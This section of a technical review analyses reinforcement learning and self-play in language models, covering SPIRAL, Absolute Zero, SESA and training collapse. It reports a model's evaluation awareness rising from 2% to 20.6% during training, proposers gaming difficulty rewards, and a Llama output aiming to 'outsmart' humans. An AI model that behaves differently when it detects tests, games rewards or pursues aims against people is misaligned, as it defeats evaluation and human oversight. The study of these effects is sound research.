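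Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied how such combinations develop by representing each Countdown solution as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers and build trees of unfamiliar shapes, which suggests that it was reusing the smaller calculations. It mastered shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with some lopsided ones. If it had only become better at writing long answers, trees of the same depth would probably not have differed so much in difficulty. Pass@k alone would not have shown this difference, because it measures only whether the final answer is right.

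### Awareness of being tested

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen unwanted habits. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that a model's awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run, although nobody had rewarded the model for noticing tests.

The idea of being tested probably came from pretraining, because the internet contains many descriptions of AI tests and the model already showed some awareness at the start of the run. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of showing this awareness, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts would be 87%, so by the pass@k standard it was already present. Pretraining does not explain the tenfold increase, because the pretraining text did not change during the run.

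The increase could have several causes. Recognising a test may help a model work out what a grader will accept, which would make the awareness a sub-skill in the full sense. It may also be a side effect of longer reasoning, which leaves more room for remarks about the situation. Or training may have made the model more likely to write down something it already represented internally. A parallel run with random rewards and responses of the same length would help separate the first explanation from the other two. So would testing whether suppressing the awareness inside the network lowers the model's reward.

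### What a decisive experiment would need

Most experiments so far lack a complete record of the pretraining data, a skill that is clearly missing from that data, or both. OLMo 2's developers publish its training data, so researchers can search it, but a search for words such as "wait" would miss passages where a writer corrects a mistake without using them. It would be safer to pretrain a model from scratch on text that researchers have generated or filtered so that it contains no examples of the skill. For backtracking, every argument in the text would have to reach its conclusion without going back to revise an earlier step.

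Researchers would then have to confirm that the skill is absent from the model as well as from the data. The base model should fail to show it in thousands of attempts, with several prompts and after training with random rewards. The training problems should start easy enough for the model to earn some rewards without the skill and become hard enough to need it. Otherwise the model might fail to learn the skill only because it never earned a reward.

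The main run would need two comparisons, one with random rewards and one that trains the model to predict the text of correct solutions. If the skill appeared only with correct rewards and improved performance on new problems, and if that improvement disappeared when researchers removed the skill from the network, human data could not have supplied it. Gandhi and colleagues have already changed what a model learns before reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues have used tasks that pretraining data could hardly contain. Combining the two approaches in a small model looks feasible, although a negative result would be weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

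## Language models trained against themselves

Self-play with language models takes two forms. A model can play a game such as poker against a copy of itself, where the rules determine the winner, or one copy can set problems for another to solve. Both start from a pretrained model, so researchers cannot rule out human data as the source of a skill, but they can test whether self-play improves the model on tasks it never practised.

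### Three games and eight tests

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, and a trading game between two players who value goods such as wood and wheat differently. The winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 in a draw. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move.

Because the two sides of a game may have unequal chances, training compares each result R with a running average b for that side of that game:

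A = R − b

Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If the first player wins 60% of games and none are drawn, its average score is +0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. Subtracting each player's average makes a win count as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2 for the first player, and as +1.2 and −0.8 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%.

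Liu and colleagues then gave the models six maths tests, a test of graduate-level science and a test of knowledge across many subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores on the eight tests.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
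| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Over three random seeds, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 after self-play and 39.6 after imitation, with margins of about 0.5, so luck does not explain the difference. Doubling the number of games to imitate did not improve imitation's result. But the large gains all came from base models. The last two models in the table, which had already had further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

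### What carried over from the games

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. The best strategy for a hand of Kuhn poker fits in a table with 12 rows, so the model can hardly have learned much mathematics from the game. If anything carried over, it was probably a way of working through problems.

To identify it, Liu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for recurring patterns of reasoning in samples of the text, then label 290 poker games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the patterns had these frequencies:

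| Pattern | In poker games | In maths solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |

The paper's list of contributions names "systematic decomposition" in place of the third pattern, but the paper gives no separate figures for it. Liu and colleagues describe the first row as near-perfect transfer. However, similar frequencies in two subjects do not show that a habit moved from one to the other, because splitting a problem into cases is also common in the human mathematics used to train base models. The labelling may have favoured the transfer interpretation, since in one prompt the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to explain why certain patterns transfer well. They checked some labels by hand but give no error rate. A better test would be to suppress case analysis during the games and measure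 whether the maths gain shrinks.

A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that early training probably taught Qwen3-4B-Base to finish its reasoning and give a usable answer, which helps on any test. Before training, games lasted 1.7 moves on average, although even one hand of poker takes two, so many must have ended early, presumably because of invalid moves. Against the model Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won less often at noughts and crosses than a player choosing random moves. Its score on the general knowledge test also rose by 11.3 points, and Octothinker's by 18.5, although the games contain almost no facts.

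Results on new games also fit this explanation. In Pig, players roll a die repeatedly to collect points but lose the turn's points if they roll a 1. Liu and colleagues attribute the poker-trained model's success at Pig to probabilistic reasoning, but the models trained only on noughts and crosses or only on trading also won at least 97.6% of their Pig games against Gemini, compared with 0.2% for the base model. The evidence that strategy carried over is better for larger versions of the training games. In poker with five cards instead of three, the self-play model won 50.1% of games, the imitation model 28.6% and the base model 21.9%.

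Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 maths problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0. Self-play followed by the maths training raised it to 46.5, and the reverse order raised it to 47.9. If self-play had taught mostly different skills, the combined gain should have been closer to the sum of the separate gains. The gains overlap heavily, as we would expect if both kinds of training mainly drew out abilities the model already had from pretraining. These scores measure how often a typical attempt succeeds, so they do not settle the pass@k dispute over whether training adds new abilities.

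*Stratagem* (2026) criticises SPIRAL for rewarding only wins and losses, which does not favour reasoning that would be useful outside the game. To address this, it gives more weight in training to games in which the model's reasoning looks general and adaptive. It reports strong transfer to mathematics and programming, but the reward is now partly shaped, because the designers specify the kind of reasoning they want.

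### Whether the opponent has to adapt

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base at Kuhn poker against opponents that did not learn. The model averaged 29.6 on the eight tests after playing Mistral-Small-3 and 33.4 after playing Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, both below its starting score of 34.0. After self-play on the same game, it averaged 43.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that an opponent that keeps improving forces the model to reason, whereas a fixed one can be beaten with a few tricks.

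The comparison confounds the opponent's adaptation with its difficulty. At step 16, the model won none of its games against Gemini. If every result is −1, the running average also approaches −1 and A approaches 0, so the model learns almost nothing. Against a copy of itself, the model wins about half the time from the start. An opponent of the right strength that never learned might work as well as self-play. Researchers could test this with a series of frozen models, moving to a stronger one whenever the learner wins too often. The learner would still face new opponents, but none that had adapted to its strategy.

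*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar maths gain from a different kind of feedback, a search that ranks alternative moves and shows their consequences. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six maths tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. SPIRAL's figures for what appear to be the same tests imply a starting average of about 32.4 for the same model. This gap of about 8 points is nearly as large as the gains attributed to self-play, so test conditions seem to matter a great deal, as the prompts did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

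In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, Kim (2026) trained a model to draft legal arguments that a recent copy of it then attacked, and rewarded the model if its argument survived. Kim compared this with a version that had no opponent but was otherwise trained the same way. A judge model that was not told which version wrote which argument preferred the competitive version's 28 times and the other's 29 times, with 9 ties. With a stronger adversary, the result was 32 to 32.

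This is weak evidence against competition. With 57 decisive judgements, the first result is compatible with a true preference of 60% for the competitive version. Kim also found that the survival reward hardly depended on the attack. The reward measured overlap with a reference list of legal authorities, but a good opposing lawyer cites different ones. In another test, an early advantage of 29% across 18 cases disappeared when Kim added 11 more.

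### Problems that the model sets itself

In the second form of self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both roles and built every task from a short program, an input and an output. Suppose that the program sorts a list, the input is [3, 1, 2] and the output is [1, 2, 3]. There are three types of task:

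- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write a program that also works for hidden pairs.

A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to find the right answer, and later checks the solver's response against it. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

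The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, unless p is 0 or 1. In those cases the reward is 0, because the solver learns little from problems it always or never solves, as with R1-Zero's training questions. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right in only one of its attempts.

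Other researchers have rewarded the proposer differently. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Meets Skill Evolution*, used 4p(1 − p), with a penalty λ when p is 0 or 1. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, rewarded the proposer when the solver scored badly. The table shows the reward the proposer would receive under each rule after five attempts, each scored 0 or 1.

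| Correct attempts out of five | Absolute Zero | Fu and colleagues | Kuba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −λ | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.96 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.64 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | −λ | −1 |

Under the last rule, the best problem is one the solver can never answer. To limit this, Kuba and colleagues penalise the model for moving too far from its original version, which discourages meaningless questions. Their tasks are general instructions whose answers no program can check, so a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer) scores the responses.

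In some runs, play degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. The researchers fixed this by having the original model rate the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale and adding the rating to both players' rewards. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct won 40.6% of comparisons with its original version, while a model trained by reinforcement learning on existing instructions won 40.9%. Ties were counted separately, and identical models would each win about a third. Self-play without those instructions therefore did about as well in this test, but the reward still depended on human preferences.

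### From code to mathematics

Absolute Zero trained Qwen2.5-7B and its programming version, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, only on programming tasks, yet their average scores on six maths tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points respectively. Zhao and colleagues report that models trained by reward on human programming problems gained only 0.65 points in maths on average.

Most of those models had less room to improve. Four of the six started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 37.0, close to the 38.4 and 39.1 that the Absolute Zero models reached. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero's gain of 15.2 points is still much larger, but the difference is smaller than the headline comparison suggests. The scores are also coarse, because each model gave one answer per question and two of the tests have only 30 questions.

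Starting ability mattered here too. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively in the combined average for programming and mathematics, whereas Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2. The Llama model gained 4.5 points when trained on human maths problems instead.

The proposer's reward contributed surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues' full method raised the combined average for Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver and prompted the current model for new problems, the average reached 45.4, about four-fifths of the full gain. Restricting the model to deduction tasks lowered the average to 43.3. Varied tasks and a reliable judge therefore seem to matter more here than training the proposer.

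Zhao and colleagues also report behaviour that they had not rewarded. On abduction tasks, the models tried one input after another until the output matched, and their responses lengthened most on these tasks. On induction tasks, they often wrote step-by-step plans as comments between lines of code. Writing such plans may be a useful sub-skill, but the models probably learned it in pretraining, since human programmers write similar comments. The researchers did not test whether removing the comments made the programs worse.

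Some of Llama's reasoning was worrying. In one response, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such training still needs human oversight. A few examples do not show that self-play caused these remarks. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know how often the original model produces them on the same tasks.

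### Skills in weights, notes and programs

The agents in *AgentGarten* improved through written playbooks, with no change to their network. Fu and colleagues combined written notes with training by reward in SESA, a search agent from July 2026. One model writes questions for given answers, and another, the solver, answers them with a search engine. When the solver fails on a problem of suitable difficulty, a separate model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, turns the failure into a written skill, with instructions on when to apply it, which mistakes to avoid and what kinds of search to try. Before each later question, the solver receives the three most relevant skills.

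Fu and colleagues tested the same trained solver with and without its notes to find out where the benefit came from. The table gives its average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.3% | 52.5% |
| Self-play without written skills | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trained with skills, tested without them | 55.7% | 58.5% |
| Trained and tested with skills | 56.2% | 59.5% |

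The third row measures what stayed in the weights. Training with skills raised the smaller model's score by 1.8 points even without the notes, and having the notes at test time added only another 0.5. With 3,125 questions, chance alone could shift such an average by about a point, so it is uncertain whether the notes help at test time.

DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the skills, so the results do not show that the agent worked them out for itself. The solver may also have absorbed some of that model's knowledge while practising with them. The initial collection of 157 skills included 15 written by people. That collection wasn't enough on its own, since accuracy was 53.5% when Fu and colleagues stopped adding skills from new failures. Having the solver write its own skills would show how much the outside model contributed.

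Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, also stored strategies outside the network, but as computer programs. In their game Car Tag, one player chases another. A pretrained model reads both players' current programs and the result of their contest, then writes an improved program for one side, and later does the same for the other. In a variant, the model also keeps an archive of different strategies and replaces a program only with a better one of a similar kind.

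The resulting programs used methods ranging from simple rules to tree search and reinforcement learning, and the best beat strong strategies designed by people. A reader can inspect these programs directly, without a probe. But the model had already learned these methods from human code in pretraining, so competition mainly selected and adjusted them. Dharna and colleagues included a baseline in which the model rewrites programs without access to any results, which helps separate the effect of competition from that of pretraining.

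### Plateaus and collapse

Self-play can keep improving a chess program for hundreds of thousands of training steps, but with language models the gains often stop much sooner. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SPIRAL's gains levelled off in longer runs. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two maths models on the models' own answers. By the third round, their scores had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds improved them little or lowered them. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) also found that scores levelled off after the third of six rounds in a related method. That method trains a model to match reference answers, so the model has little left to gain once it matches them.

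*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model sets its own problems, the proposer learns over long runs to make them artificially complicated. These problems earn a reward for difficulty but teach the solver nothing useful. The reward measures whether a problem is hard for the solver, not whether solving it helps with anything else. Chess avoids this because players are rewarded for winning, which gets harder as the opponent gets stronger. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a less obvious failure, in which new problems look different but require the same few skills.

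Training can also reinforce wrong answers. Without a reliable judge, some methods reward the solver for giving its own most common answer. If six of eight attempts make the same mistake, training makes that mistake more likely. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared this reward with others, and separately varied how strictly problems were filtered before entering training. Training stayed stable under every reward tested when the filter was strict, and under none of them without the filter. When the solver was rewarded only for consistency, giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up the collapse. The proposer then supplied clean problems on which the solver quickly learned to agree with itself.

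To get past the plateau, Bailey and colleagues give the model a third role, as a guide that scores each new problem by how natural it is and how relevant it is to theorems the solver has not yet proved. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, this method passed the final success rate of their best ordinary reinforcement learning run in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 671 billion given four attempts at each. The plateau is therefore not a fixed limit, at least where a program can verify the answers. But the target theorems came from outside the self-play loop, so the model no longer chose entirely for itself what was worth learning.
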